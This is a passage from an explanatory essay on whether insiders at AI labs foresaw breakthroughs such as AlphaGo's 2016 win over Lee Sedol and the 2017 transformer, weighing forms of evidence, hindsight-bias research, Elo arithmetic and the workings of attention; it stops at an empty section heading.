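# Did AI lab insiders see earlier deep-learning breakthroughs coming?

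## What would it take to show that an insider foresaw a breakthrough?

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Between 2016 and 2022 it produced a series of results that changed what researchers, and then the public, thought computers could do. Some of the people who built these systems remember expecting the results, while others remember being astonished. Which of them is right matters because the same laboratories now make forecasts about their next systems, and governments and investors have to decide how far to believe them.

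The record consists of five cases. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one. In June 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, published the transformer, the design underlying the later systems in this list. In May 2020 OpenAI, a laboratory in San Francisco, described GPT-3, a program that writes text and can pick up a new task from a few examples. From 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed ways to train AI systems on people's judgements of their output, and by January 2022 OpenAI was offering customers versions of GPT-3 trained in this way to follow instructions. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public, and millions of people began using it within weeks.

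An insider, in the strict sense, is someone who worked at a lab on the system in question or its direct predecessor. Executives, colleagues on other projects and staff at rival labs had different information, so their expectations need to be considered separately.

### Neural networks, training and compute

All five cases involve neural networks. A neural network is a large collection of simple mathematical functions, called neurons, each of which computes its output from a weighted average of its inputs. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the field's turning point in 2012, uses the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input is the brightness of each pixel in an image, and its output is a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The weights are random at first, so the answers are too. Training runs the network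 on one example after another and adjusts the weights slightly each time to raise the probability of the right answer and lower the others. After enough examples, the network gives sensible answers for images that were not in its training data.

Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training or running such a network, and it turned out to matter a great deal. AlexNet, the University of Toronto network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and set off the boom, was similar in design to networks of the 1990s but much bigger. It had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a well-known network from 1998. Its makers could train a network that large only because they had graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, and far more labelled images. Since then, much of the guesswork in the field has been about what a known method would do with more data and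 compute.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", a good one assigns a high probability to "Paris". By repeatedly adding a likely word and predicting again from the longer text, the model can write whole paragraphs. Reinforcement learning is a different training method, in which the program acts and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. In Go, the reward can be for winning. An assistant that answers questions has no such score, so developers use one that approximates what people prefer.

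### Four things a person might foresee

"They saw it coming" can mean that insiders foresaw any of four things: that a method would work at all (feasibility), roughly when it would work (timing), what the finished system would be able to do (capability), or how much the result would matter to the field or the public (significance).

A forecast can easily be right about one of these and wrong about the others. Suppose an engineer at a weather service writes in 2010 that a neural network will predict rain from radar images, probably around 2025, that it will manage twenty minutes ahead, and that a few airports will find it useful. A colleague gets it to work in 2014. It predicts rain two hours ahead, and within a few years farms and insurers have reorganised their business around it. The engineer was right about feasibility, eleven years out on timing, far too low on capability and wrong about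 significance, but could still truthfully say "I always knew it would work" in an interview in 2020.

So each verdict must be about a particular person or team, a particular case and a particular kind of foresight. Three verdicts are possible. An insider *expected it* if, before the event, they thought it more likely than not that something close to the actual result would happen. An insider *was surprised* if they had thought the result unlikely, or had expected it at a very different time or in a much weaker form. An insider *missed its significance* if they knew about the method or the result but did not see how much would follow from it. Someone can correctly expect a system to work and still miss its significance, and they will not remember being surprised when it worked. Often the record supports no verdict, because a researcher who wrote nothing down may have expected the result or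 may never have thought about it.

### What counts as evidence

The best evidence is a dated forecast or bet made before anyone knew the outcome. It records what the person was willing to commit to, and other people can score it if it includes a probability and a deadline. A bet also shows what odds the person accepted. Someone who stakes $100 to win $100 presumably thinks the event more likely than not. Someone who stakes $100 to win $1,000 need only think its chance is better than one in eleven, so winning a long-shot bet does not show that the winner expected to win. A single forecast cannot show skill, because someone who predicts a breakthrough every year will be right in the year it arrives. A correct forecast therefore means little without a search for the same person's misses. A company's public forecast may be partly advertising, so an email to colleagues who will remember it is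 usually better evidence.

Dated spending and staffing decisions come next. They are harder to fake than words because they use up money and staff time, but they establish only a lower bound on someone's confidence. If a project costs *C* and would be worth *V* if it succeeded, a laboratory that cares about its average return should fund it whenever the probability of success *p* satisfies *p* × *V* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*V*. A project that costs $10 million and would be worth $200 million is therefore worth funding at any probability above 5%, and a laboratory may fund twenty such projects while expecting nearly all of them to fail.

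Spending can also be weak evidence of foresight because the money may have had another purpose. Nvidia, the chipmaker, spent heavily on CUDA, a platform it announced in 2006 so that its graphics chips could do other kinds of calculation. According to Understanding AI, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was not specifically thinking about AI and hoped for customers in fields like weather simulation and oil exploration. Training neural networks later became a major use of CUDA, so the company's accounts alone could make the investment look like a bet on AI. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who led the building of the image collection behind AlexNet's victory, strained her research budget for more than two years to finish it. She foresaw that more data would help, but not that neural networks would be what made use of it. "Most of us saw the neural network as a dusty artifact," she wrote in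 her memoir.

Statements in research papers are weaker evidence than spending, even though papers are dated too. Authors normally write a paper after the experiment has worked, so it cannot show that they expected it to work. It is better evidence of how significant they thought the result was, because they wrote before the wider reaction, and of what they thought might come next. Even on those points, a paper may not reflect exactly what they believed, because authors want to sound important to reviewers and careful to critics, and a sentence in a paper with thirty authors may be nobody's exact opinion.

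Recollections rank last as evidence, but they are often all there is, and they are sometimes indispensable because few documents record why a team dropped one idea and kept another. Management researchers dispute how unreliable recollections are. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to describe their firms' current strategies and two years later asked them what those strategies had been. The two accounts disagreed in 58% of cases. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the situation "not so dire", arguing that retrospective reports are usable if the measure that produces them is reliable enough. Golden (1997), in *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research*, replied that Miller, Cardinal and Glick had left out important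 aspects of the original work.

Both sides were arguing about a firm's strategy, which is fairly public. An insider's private expectations are harder to remember accurately. In *Evidence based on recollection*, an extract from a ruling in a commercial dispute, the English judge Leggatt (2013) wrote that "memory is especially unreliable when it comes to recalling past beliefs." He concluded that a judge in a commercial case should place little if any reliance on what witnesses remember of meetings and conversations, and should work from the documents. He still thought testimony was useful, mainly because cross-examination gives a chance to test the documents. His rule is reasonable for the history of AI too, but laboratories keep most of their documents private and no court compels them to release them.

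### Hindsight bias

The main reason to put recollection last is hindsight bias. Once people know an outcome, they tend to remember having thought it more likely than they did. A classic demonstration, Fischhoff and Beyth's *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), used President Nixon's visits to Peking and Moscow in 1972. Before a trip, the two psychologists gave students at two Israeli universities a list of fifteen possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once or the Americans and the Soviets agreeing on a joint space programme, and asked them to give each a probability from 0 to 100%. They didn't tell the students that there would be a second round. Some time after the trip, they asked the students to fill in the same probabilities from memory or, where they had forgotten, to put down what they would have said at the time. The students then reported which outcomes they believed had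 happened.

For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students whose errors leaned one way or the other remembered probabilities higher than they had actually given. The figure was 67% when the two rounds were two weeks apart and 84% when they were three months or more apart, although that difference is at the very edge of statistical significance with so few people (116 in the combined groups). The effect was weak for events that had not happened, where 57% leaned toward remembering probabilities that were too low, which could easily be chance.

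The shifts were not small. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median answers for events that the students thought had occurred:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability

On this line, a student who had originally given such an event a 20% chance would remember having said about 61%. The remembered predictions also made events seem much less surprising than they had been. Students believed that 10% of the outcomes they had given no chance did happen, yet they remembered giving at least a 30% chance to nearly everything they believed had happened. Students who had missed the first round and reconstructed what they would have predicted leaned in much the same direction. Making a prediction seems to do little to protect one's memory of it, but a written prediction can be checked later.

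Later research has mostly upheld the effect, at a moderate size. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found an average shift of 0.39 standard deviations. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) pooled 122 studies and called the effect small, but its correlation of 0.17 converts to about 0.35 on the same scale, close to the later estimate. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) found the bias again with the before-and-after design of the Nixon study. Results are more mixed for a companion experiment, also by Fischhoff, in which people read about historical episodes with or without the ending. The entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* in FORRT's register of replications lists one success, with 890 participants,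 and two failures.

Engineers judging their own project are more like the founders studied in *An investigation of hindsight bias in nascent venture activity* (Cassar and Craig, 2009) than like students judging a president's travels. The sample was 198 Americans who had tried to start businesses and given up. While still trying, they put their chances of success at 77.3% on average. After quitting, they remembered having put them at 58.8%. They were first asked how likely the business was to be operating in five years, and later how likely they had thought it was to become an operating business at all. The second outcome was easier to reach, which should have raised the remembered figure, so the change in wording probably does not explain the drop.

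It is unclear whether expertise protects AI researchers from hindsight bias. In *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the field, Roese and Vohs (2012) describe one pooled analysis that found less bias among experts and a later, larger one that found no relation. They suggest that expertise helps where feedback is clear and frequent, as it is for chess players and weather forecasters. A machine-learning engineer gets that kind of feedback on whether a training run is going well, but gets feedback on whether the public will care about a product perhaps once in a career.

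Roese and Vohs also describe an experiment in which people watched or read a sequence of events and estimated along the way how it would end. Once they knew the ending, they tried to reproduce their estimates. They recalled the shape of their growing confidence quite well but placed all of it too early. The whole sequence lasted less than a minute, so the experiment is limited evidence about memory over longer periods. But if the same thing happens over years, an engineer who became convinced in the spring, when the first good results came in, may sincerely remember having been convinced the previous autumn, and so believe they predicted the results that convinced them.

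Hindsight bias tends to make people forget that they were surprised. Someone who says years later that a breakthrough astonished them is therefore more believable than someone who says they saw it coming, unless the person claiming surprise has some reason to prefer that story.

### Motives, and who gets the interview

Insiders sometimes have reasons to misstate what they foresaw. A reputation for foresight helps them raise money, attract staff and win arguments about what to build next. Professional forecasters also have reason to seem prescient. The Center for the Study of Intelligence, a research centre within the CIA, observes that intelligence analysts rarely appear, "or allow themselves to appear", very surprised by events. But a researcher can also gain by saying that nobody expected a result, which makes it sound more like a discovery and shares the credit graciously. If the result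 did harm, "I never could have seen it coming" is also a defence. Roese and Vohs report that people tend to say this about setbacks they had some control over, while bystanders to a defeat claim to have known all along.

It is hard to predict how success biases a founder's memory of the odds. Cassar and Craig, who had data only on failures, suggested that a successful founder might remember high odds, because the business did succeed, or low odds, because beating low odds reflects better on the founder. Either could also happen to an AI researcher whose system worked. It is doubtful how much wanting to look good alters memory. *Can knowledge of election results change recall of our predictions*, a 2019 study of voters, describes the evidence for motivational causes of hindsight bias as generally weak. But someone with shares in the company can remember accurately and still choose what to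 mention in an interview.

The last distortion is that journalists and historians seek out people whose projects succeeded. It would remain even if everyone remembered perfectly and spoke candidly. If ninety of a hundred research teams have leaders who are sure of success, and ten projects succeed for reasons unrelated to the leaders' confidence, then on average nine of the ten successful leaders will have been sure. Interviews with those ten would make confidence look like foresight, because they would leave out the leaders who failed, nine in ten of whom were just as sure. The founders who had put their chances at 77.3% are a real example of confident people who failed, as every one of them had given up.

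## Did DeepMind expect AlphaGo to beat Lee Sedol?

By March 2016 AlphaGo's developers had good reason to think it could beat Lee Sedol, but no reliable way to estimate how likely that was. Their beliefs are easier to trace than most because they published a paper on an early version in December 2014, announced in January 2016 that a later one had beaten a professional, and talked about the match in public soon after it ended. None of these documents gives a probability of winning, so one has to infer the team's expectations from what its members wrote, measured and did.

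In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. There are about 10^170 possible positions, far too many for a program to search through. A chess program can look some way ahead and score the positions it reaches with a formula that starts from counting the pieces. Nobody had found a good formula for Go, where the value of a stone can depend on a fight on the other side of the board. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014), the first paper from the AlphaGo team, reported that many researchers had concluded that a program could not learn one either.

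### The network of 2014

The project began in 2013 with two DeepMind researchers, David Silver and Aja Huang. Chris Maddison, a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, joined in 2014, and Ilya Sutskever of Google Brain, a separate AI group at Google, advised him. This history comes from Hurley's article *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, which is based on interviews with team members almost ten years after the match. The core team never had more than about twelve people.

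These four researchers took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games that people had played on an internet Go server and trained a twelve-layer convolutional neural network to predict the human player's move from each position. This kind of network looks for the same local patterns everywhere in its input and had recently done very well at recognising images. On positions it had not seen in training, its first choice matched the human move 55% of the time. Some of the strongest Go programs of the day matched it 35% to 39% of the time. Huang, a strong amateur player ranked 6 dan, scored 52% on a random sample from the same test, with a margin of about six points either way.

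The researchers then had the network play whole games, always choosing the move it rated most probable, without looking ahead. It beat GNU Go, an older program that relied on conventional search, in 97% of games. Most of its strength came from its size. A three-layer network with few filters (the pattern detectors within a layer) won only 3.4% of its games against GNU Go. Stronger programs still beat the big network easily. Pachi, which chose moves by simulating many games, lost to it about half the time with 10,000 simulations per move, but won 89% of games with 100,000.

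Two other results probably mattered more than the score against GNU Go to an insider deciding whether to continue. The network did almost as well on new positions as on those it had trained on, which Maddison and colleagues took as a sign that it could be improved further. They also added a search that explored the consequences of the moves the network rated highest, and this version beat the network alone in 87% of games.

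By December 2014 the team believed, on good evidence, that a neural network could learn the kind of Go knowledge that others had thought unlearnable. They wrote that their result went against previous beliefs and that their goal was a strong Go program. This account, written at the time, shows that they partly foresaw feasibility, but only partly, because the experiment had already worked when they wrote it up. They did not predict that a program would beat a top professional, or when, and they described the gap between professionals and programs as considerable. Two other researchers, Clark and Storkey, had independently pursued the same idea and trained an eight-layer network that beat GNU Go in 86% of games.

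### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo as it stood in October 2015 had two networks and a search. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, the blog post in which DeepMind announced the program, explained how they fitted together. (Demis Hassabis was the laboratory's co-founder and chief executive.)

The *policy network* was a successor to the 2014 network. The team trained it on 30 million moves from expert games until it predicted the human move 57% of the time. Then they had it play thousands of games against versions of itself and used reinforcement learning to make it more likely to choose moves that led to wins. The *value network* estimated which side would win from a given position. The team trained it on self-play games, using the final result of each game as the right answer.

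The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, used the first network to decide which moves to examine and the second to avoid following every line to the end of the game. Starting from the position on the board, it followed promising moves and replies until it reached a position it had not yet examined. The value network estimated the winner from there, and a much cruder and faster player finished the game from the same point to provide a second estimate. AlphaGo combined the two results and used them to update the average score of every move on the path. It repeated this process many thousands of times, then played the move that had come out best.

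Which moves count as promising depends on a simple rule. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, a 2017 paper on a successor called AlphaGo Zero, set it out and described this part of the search as almost identical in the earlier program. At each position the search takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of passes through the position, n is the number that tried this particular move, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look natural to the policy network and have not had much attention yet. It shrinks as n grows, so after enough passes the results count for more than the network's first impression.

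For example, in an even position after 10,000 passes, with c set to 1 and Q at 0 for every move, suppose the policy network gives an obvious move a probability of 30% and the search has tried it 3,000 times. Its bonus is 0.3 × 100 / 3,001, or about 0.01. An odd move with a probability of one in 10,000 that the search has never tried has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 / 1, which is also 0.01, so the search is about to try it for the first time. If the value network then rates the result at +0.2, the odd move's total jumps to about 0.205 and the search returns to it repeatedly. If the rating is poor, the search drops the move and may not return to it for a long time. This is how a program that started by imitating people could play a move that hardly anyone would play, and it mattered in two of the games in Seoul.

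Dean (2026), who had taught AlphaGo to a reinforcement learning class at Cornell, calls its components fairly standard in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*. The team could not deduce from the design how strong the combination would be, so they had to measure it.

### Fan Hui, and what the team said in January 2016

DeepMind first tested AlphaGo against other Go programs. Running on a single machine, it won 499 of 500 games against the best of them. DeepMind then invited Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and three-time European champion, to its London office. AlphaGo beat him 5–0 in a closed-door match between 5 and 9 October 2015. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap on a full-size board.

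That score makes the program look a little better than it was. AlphaGo and Fan Hui also played five informal games with much less time to think, and Fan won two of them, according to RealKM's *How Google's AlphaGo beat a Go world champion*. So AlphaGo's overall record against its only professional opponent was eight wins in ten games.

DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with a match against Lee Sedol in March. Silver and Hassabis wrote that experts had expected a program to need at least another ten years to beat one of the world's elite players. They were careful about their own expectations, saying that their goal was to beat the best human players and that the match "should prove to be a fascinating contest". A company that has just announced a public match is unlikely to say much more, whatever it privately thinks.

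One member of the team was less careful in a personal blog post dated 26 January 2016, which shares the title of the team's scientific paper, *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*. The post described Go as the only major board game in which people, "or at least top professionals", could still beat computers, then added "No more." Read literally, this means AlphaGo was already better than the top professionals, six weeks before it played one. The writer may just have been celebrating the Fan Hui result, which did not support so broad a claim. The claim was also slightly wrong, since Lee won a game.

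DeepMind's decision to challenge Lee is also evidence that it expected to win, but only weak evidence. The $1 million prize it put up was very little to Google, its owner, and even a narrow loss to Lee would have been a striking result for a program in 2016. By the rule for spending decisions given earlier, the match was therefore worth holding at quite low odds, and a team that put its chances of winning at one in four could sensibly have gone ahead.

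The best account of what the team believed just before the match comes from Maddison, who went to Seoul and spoke to his university at the end of the match for the University of Toronto's *Behind the scenes at Google DeepMind Challenge Match*. He said, "We had internal tests that gave us confidence in our chances." But he added that the only human benchmark was Fan Hui in October, and that the team did not know how strong AlphaGo had since become against someone of Lee's standard. Maddison was recalling what the team had believed only days earlier, and his account seems credible partly because he did not claim after the victory that he had been sure of it.

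### What an 80% win rate is worth

Maddison's two statements are compatible, and some arithmetic shows how. Suppose that in February 2016 the team's newest version was winning 80% of its games against the version that had played Fan Hui. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use to rate each other, converts such win rates into points. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's chance of winning a game is

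p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Solving for D gives D = 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)). For p = 0.8, that is 400 × log₁₀ 4, or about 240 points.

The chance of winning a match is higher than the chance of winning a game. To take a best-of-five match, the stronger side can win the first three games, or lose one of the first three and win the fourth, or lose two of the first four and win the fifth. If each game is independent, the total probability is

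p³ + 3p³(1 − p) + 6p³(1 − p)²

which for p = 0.8 is 0.512 + 0.307 + 0.123, or about 94%. DeepMind and Lee had agreed to play all five games whatever happened, but this does not affect who wins at least three.

| Chance of winning one game | Elo advantage | Chance of winning the match | Chance of winning four or five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 19% |
| 60% | 70 | 68% | 34% |
| 70% | 147 | 84% | 53% |
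| 80% | 241 | 94% | 74% |

It would have been a mistake, though, to put AlphaGo's chance against Lee at 94% on the strength of this result. The 80% measures the new program against the old one. To get from there to Lee, the team needed a sum of three gaps:

new AlphaGo minus Lee = (new AlphaGo minus old AlphaGo) + (old AlphaGo minus Fan Hui) + (Fan Hui minus Lee)

In this example the first gap is 240 points. The second is also 240, based on the old version's eight wins in ten games against Fan Hui. If Fan Hui was 480 points weaker than Lee, and so would beat him about one game in seventeen, the third gap cancels the other two and each side has an even chance of winning the match in Seoul. The second gap is also very uncertain, because eight wins in ten games are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, and half of those games were played at a faster pace than the others.

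The first gap has a problem that playing more games would not fix. A new version that has learned from its own games and its predecessor's may have the same blind spots. Imagine a type of position that both versions misjudge badly and never play towards, because neither rates it as advantageous. In a thousand test games, neither version loses because of it. Now suppose a human player finds such a position in 40% of games and wins all of those, while the program wins 80% of the rest. The program's chance of winning each game is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, and its chance of winning the match falls from 94% to 46%. The internal test results would be the same whether or not the human could find such positions.

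The AlphaGo researchers knew about this. When Silver and colleagues published ratings for all their programs in 2017, they included the results against Fan Hui and Lee because the ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". On that scale, the version that beat Fan Hui was rated 3,144, and the version that beat Lee five months later was rated 3,739. The 595-point difference means the later version would be expected to win about 97% of games against the earlier one, a much bigger improvement than in the example above.

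The team made AlphaGo stronger in several ways. They made its policy and value networks larger and trained them for longer. They also retrained the value network on fast games played by the full program, including its search. The earlier version had learned from games between policy networks alone. They repeated this process several times, so that better play produced better training data. They also replaced 176 graphics chips with 48 of Google's new TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, which let the program evaluate more positions in the time available.

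These ratings include the result of the match, so we can't use them to judge what the team should have predicted. We can use them to compare AlphaGo with Ke Jie, the best human player in 2017, who had a rating of about 3,700 according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). The comparison is rough because his rating may come from a different list. Taken at face value, the ratings imply that the October version of AlphaGo would have won about 4% of its games against Ke, and the March version about 56%. Go professionals who studied the Fan Hui games gave AlphaGo a 5 to 10% chance in each game against Lee, which looks like a fair judgement of the program they had seen. The team's main advantage over these professionals was knowing about the five months of improvement since then.

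### What surprised the team in Seoul

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. Google wrote in a statement afterwards that this was "to everyone's surprise, including ours". In Hurley's article, Silver recalls that AlphaGo "had come in as a massive underdog". Both remarks seem to contradict Maddison's confidence in the internal tests.

Someone could have been confident before the match and still surprised by the score. A person who gave AlphaGo a 60% chance in each game would have expected it to win the match, with a probability of 68%, but would have thought it unlikely to win four or more games. Silver's remark is also ambiguous, because the Go world certainly saw AlphaGo as an underdog, whatever its makers thought.

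Politeness is also a reason to discount the word "surprise" in Google's victory statement. Hindsight bias usually makes an admission of surprise more believable, but Google was writing about a much-loved champion who had just lost in his own country, and the same statement quotes a Korean saying about not being arrogant when you win. Google would have written the same sentence out of politeness even if it had expected the win. Maddison's remark that the team felt "relief and excitement" after the first game is more informative, because people don't feel relief at a result they took for granted.

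On the evidence, the team thought AlphaGo had a good chance of winning. They probably thought a win more likely than not, though no document proves this. They roughly foresaw how capable the program would be, but only late. Fourteen months before the match, their network, playing without search, was losing about nine in ten games to Pachi at full strength.

Two moves surprised DeepMind's team more than the overall result did. The first was AlphaGo's 37th in the second game, a stone placed on the fifth line from the edge in a largely empty part of the board. Professional commentators at first took it for a mistake. Lee spent more than twelve minutes on his reply and eventually lost the game. The engineers looked at the program's calculations and found that it had put the chance of a human playing that move at one in 10,000. Its search had still kept returning to the move because it rated the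 resulting positions as good.

The team had not foreseen that move, but they had designed AlphaGo to be capable of something like it. In January Silver and Hassabis had written that they wanted to do more than mimic human players, and that AlphaGo had learned to discover new strategies for itself. Seeing it do so this plainly in Seoul, against such a strong opponent, seems to have struck them. In the documentary about the match, Silver said that the program "went beyond its human guide" and came up with something new.

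The second move was Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, a wedge between two of AlphaGo's stones. AlphaGo had given that move, too, a chance of one in 10,000, and it played badly afterward. Judging by the search rule, a likely reason is that the search gives very few early passes to a reply the policy network considers so improbable, so it can commit to a line of play before examining the one answer that refutes it. Maddison said at the time that it was hard to tell which weakness had caused the loss.

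The team's reaction suggests that the loss surprised them. Silver cancelled the next day's sightseeing, and the researchers spent the time looking for a fault in the program, to find out whether it was, in Hurley's word, "hallucinating". They found no bug. "The bug was that Lee Sedol came up with an ingenuous move," Ioannis Antonoglou, a member of the team, told Hurley (presumably meaning "ingenious"). Losing one game in five should not have surprised anyone, since even a program with an 80% chance of winning each game wins all five only about a third of the time. But after three wins in a row, the researchers evidently thought a malfunction at least as likely as a good move by their opponent. Their tests had not prepared them for an opponent who could find a weakness during the match.

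### The audience and the next step

DeepMind's clearest misjudgement was about how many people would follow the match. Google wrote that the attention it received "exceeded even our wildest imaginations". Tens of millions of people in China watched the live streams, shops in Korea sold more Go boards, and a hashtag about the match drew 200 million page views on the Chinese network Sina Weibo. DeepMind had plainly hoped for publicity, since it had hired a hotel in Seoul, put up a large prize and broadcast the games. It foresaw public interest but greatly underestimated the scale. This surprise is easier to believe than surprise at the score, because it did not flatter Lee or anyone else.

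The researchers also seem to have underestimated how much further the method could go. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and used no human games. After 36 hours of training it outperformed the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for months, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to nil. Silver and colleagues introduced the 36-hour result with the word "surprisingly". Researchers use that word partly to make a finding sound interesting, but there is some reason to take it seriously here. If the team had known in 2015 that a simpler program could learn faster without human examples, they probably would not have taken the more complicated one to Seoul.

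It is less clear how much they thought the victory would matter beyond games. In January 2016, Silver and Hassabis wrote that they hoped their methods could "one day" help with problems such as modelling the climate and analysing disease. In a statement after the win in March, Google said that the match "bodes well" for such uses, called it one small but significant step, and added that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was still a long way off. Ten years later, after a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that he "knew the moment we won the match in Seoul" that the technology was ready for science. He may well have felt that certain in private, but the 2016 statements express only hope, and the certainty appears only in the later account.

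## Did the transformer's inventors know what they had?

The eight researchers who published the transformer in June 2017 tested it mainly on translation, but they expected it to be useful for much more and were already working on other uses when the paper came out. Most of them do not seem to have foreseen chatbots or their popularity. Expecting the transformer to be widely useful is easy to confuse with foreseeing chatbots, now that a chatbot is its best-known use.

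All eight inventors count as insiders. Ashish Vaswani, Noam Shazeer, Niki Parmar, Jakob Uszkoreit, Llion Jones and Łukasz Kaiser worked at Google. Illia Polosukhin helped start the project but left Google in early 2017, and Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate intern from the University of Toronto.

### Reading a sentence all at once

In 2016 the leading translation programs used recurrent neural networks, which read a sentence one word at a time. After each word, the network updates its hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the text so far. Each update depends on the previous one, so the network can't process a word until it has processed the one before. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues called this word-by-word dependence a "fundamental constraint". It means a recurrent network can't make full use of a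 graphics chip, which can do many calculations at once.

Recurrent networks also have trouble connecting words that are far apart. Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, a post on Google's research blog, used the example "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river." Until the last word, the bank could be the kind that holds money. A recurrent network has to carry that ambiguity through every step in between, and the more steps there are, the harder the connection is to learn. Long short-term memory (LSTM), a design from the 1990s, helped networks retain information for longer, but LSTM networks still read the words in order.

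Attention is a way for a network to take information directly from any word in the text, however far away. Since 2014 researchers had been adding it to recurrent networks. Vaswani and colleagues kept the attention and removed the recurrence. In their design, each word has three lists of numbers, which the network calculates using weights it learns in training. The query describes what sort of information would help to interpret the word, the key describes what sort of information the word can supply to others, and the value is the information itself. If Q, K and V are tables holding the queries, keys and values of all the words, then

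Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

The product QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of words, found by multiplying one word's query by the other's key, number by number, and adding up the results. Each key is a list of d_k numbers. Softmax turns a word's scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. The output for each word is the weighted average of all the values.

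This example uses three words from Uszkoreit's sentence. Each key has four numbers, so √d_k is 2, and the query for "bank" is (1, 1, 1, 1). Each value has two numbers, which stand for "money" and "water" here to make the result readable, though they have no such labels in a real network.

| Word | Key | Score with "bank" | Score ÷ 2 | Weight | Value (money, water) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrived | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
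| bank | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |
| river | (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (0, 2) |

The new representation of "bank" is 0.24 × (1, 1) + 0.67 × (0, 2), or about (0.24, 1.58). The word started out equally about money and water, and after one step it is mostly about water.

Dividing by √d_k keeps the weights from becoming too extreme. Each of the transformer's keys had 64 numbers, and the scores for random lists of that length typically differ by about 8. Without the division, a difference of 8 would make one weight about 3,000 times another, and training could barely change it. With the division, the ratio is about 2.7.

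The published model ran eight of these calculations side by side in each layer, with six layers to read the original sentence and six to write the translation. Because attention by itself ignores word order, the team added a pattern of numbers to each word to mark its position. The reading half processed a twenty-word sentence in six rounds, each covering all the words at once. A single recurrent layer would need twenty steps in a row.

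The drawback is that the network compares every word with every other. Twenty words need 400 comparisons. A small picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with each pixel treated as a word, needs more than four billion. The team knew this in 2017, which affects how one should read their plans for images.

### The results of June 2017

Translation researchers usually compare systems by BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely a program's output matches human translations. Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight P100 graphics chips. The base model, with 65 million weights, took 12 hours to train, and the big one, with 213 million, took three and a half days.

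| System | English–German BLEU | Training compute (operations) | English–French BLEU | Training compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10^19 | 40.56 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10^19 | 41.29 | 1.2 × 10^21 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10^18 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10^19 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

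An ensemble combines the predictions of several models, which raises both the score and the bill. The big transformer's 28.4 in German beat the best ensemble by two points, but it took slightly more compute than the best single model. The base model is the more striking result for German, since it beat every earlier system with about a sixth of the compute of the best single one. In French the base model came last among the systems compared, and the big one set the record at about a fifth of the best single model's cost. (The paper's abstract and results table give the French score as 41.8, but its discussion of the results gives 41.0, which would have beaten the single models and not the best ensembles.)

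The team also tried a four-layer transformer on parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure. With little tuning it outperformed most of the specialised programs that researchers had spent years on. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that it did "surprisingly well". As with AlphaGo Zero, "surprisingly" may be partly salesmanship, but they used it about the one experiment that tested whether the design worked for anything besides translation.

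On a 2025 episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, *The AI Pioneer Developing New Kinds of Medicine*, Uszkoreit said that it took many months before the model looked like more than a curiosity. He thinks they all realised it was special when it had the best score on several translation tasks, with about a tenth of the usual training compute, and was still improving quickly. The abstract of Vaswani et al. (2017) in the conference proceedings supports his claim that it was still improving. It gives lower scores than the final paper, 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French, and is probably the version they first submitted. So by the spring of 2017 the team knew they had a better translation system, but these scores don't show what they expected beyond that.

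### What the team put in writing

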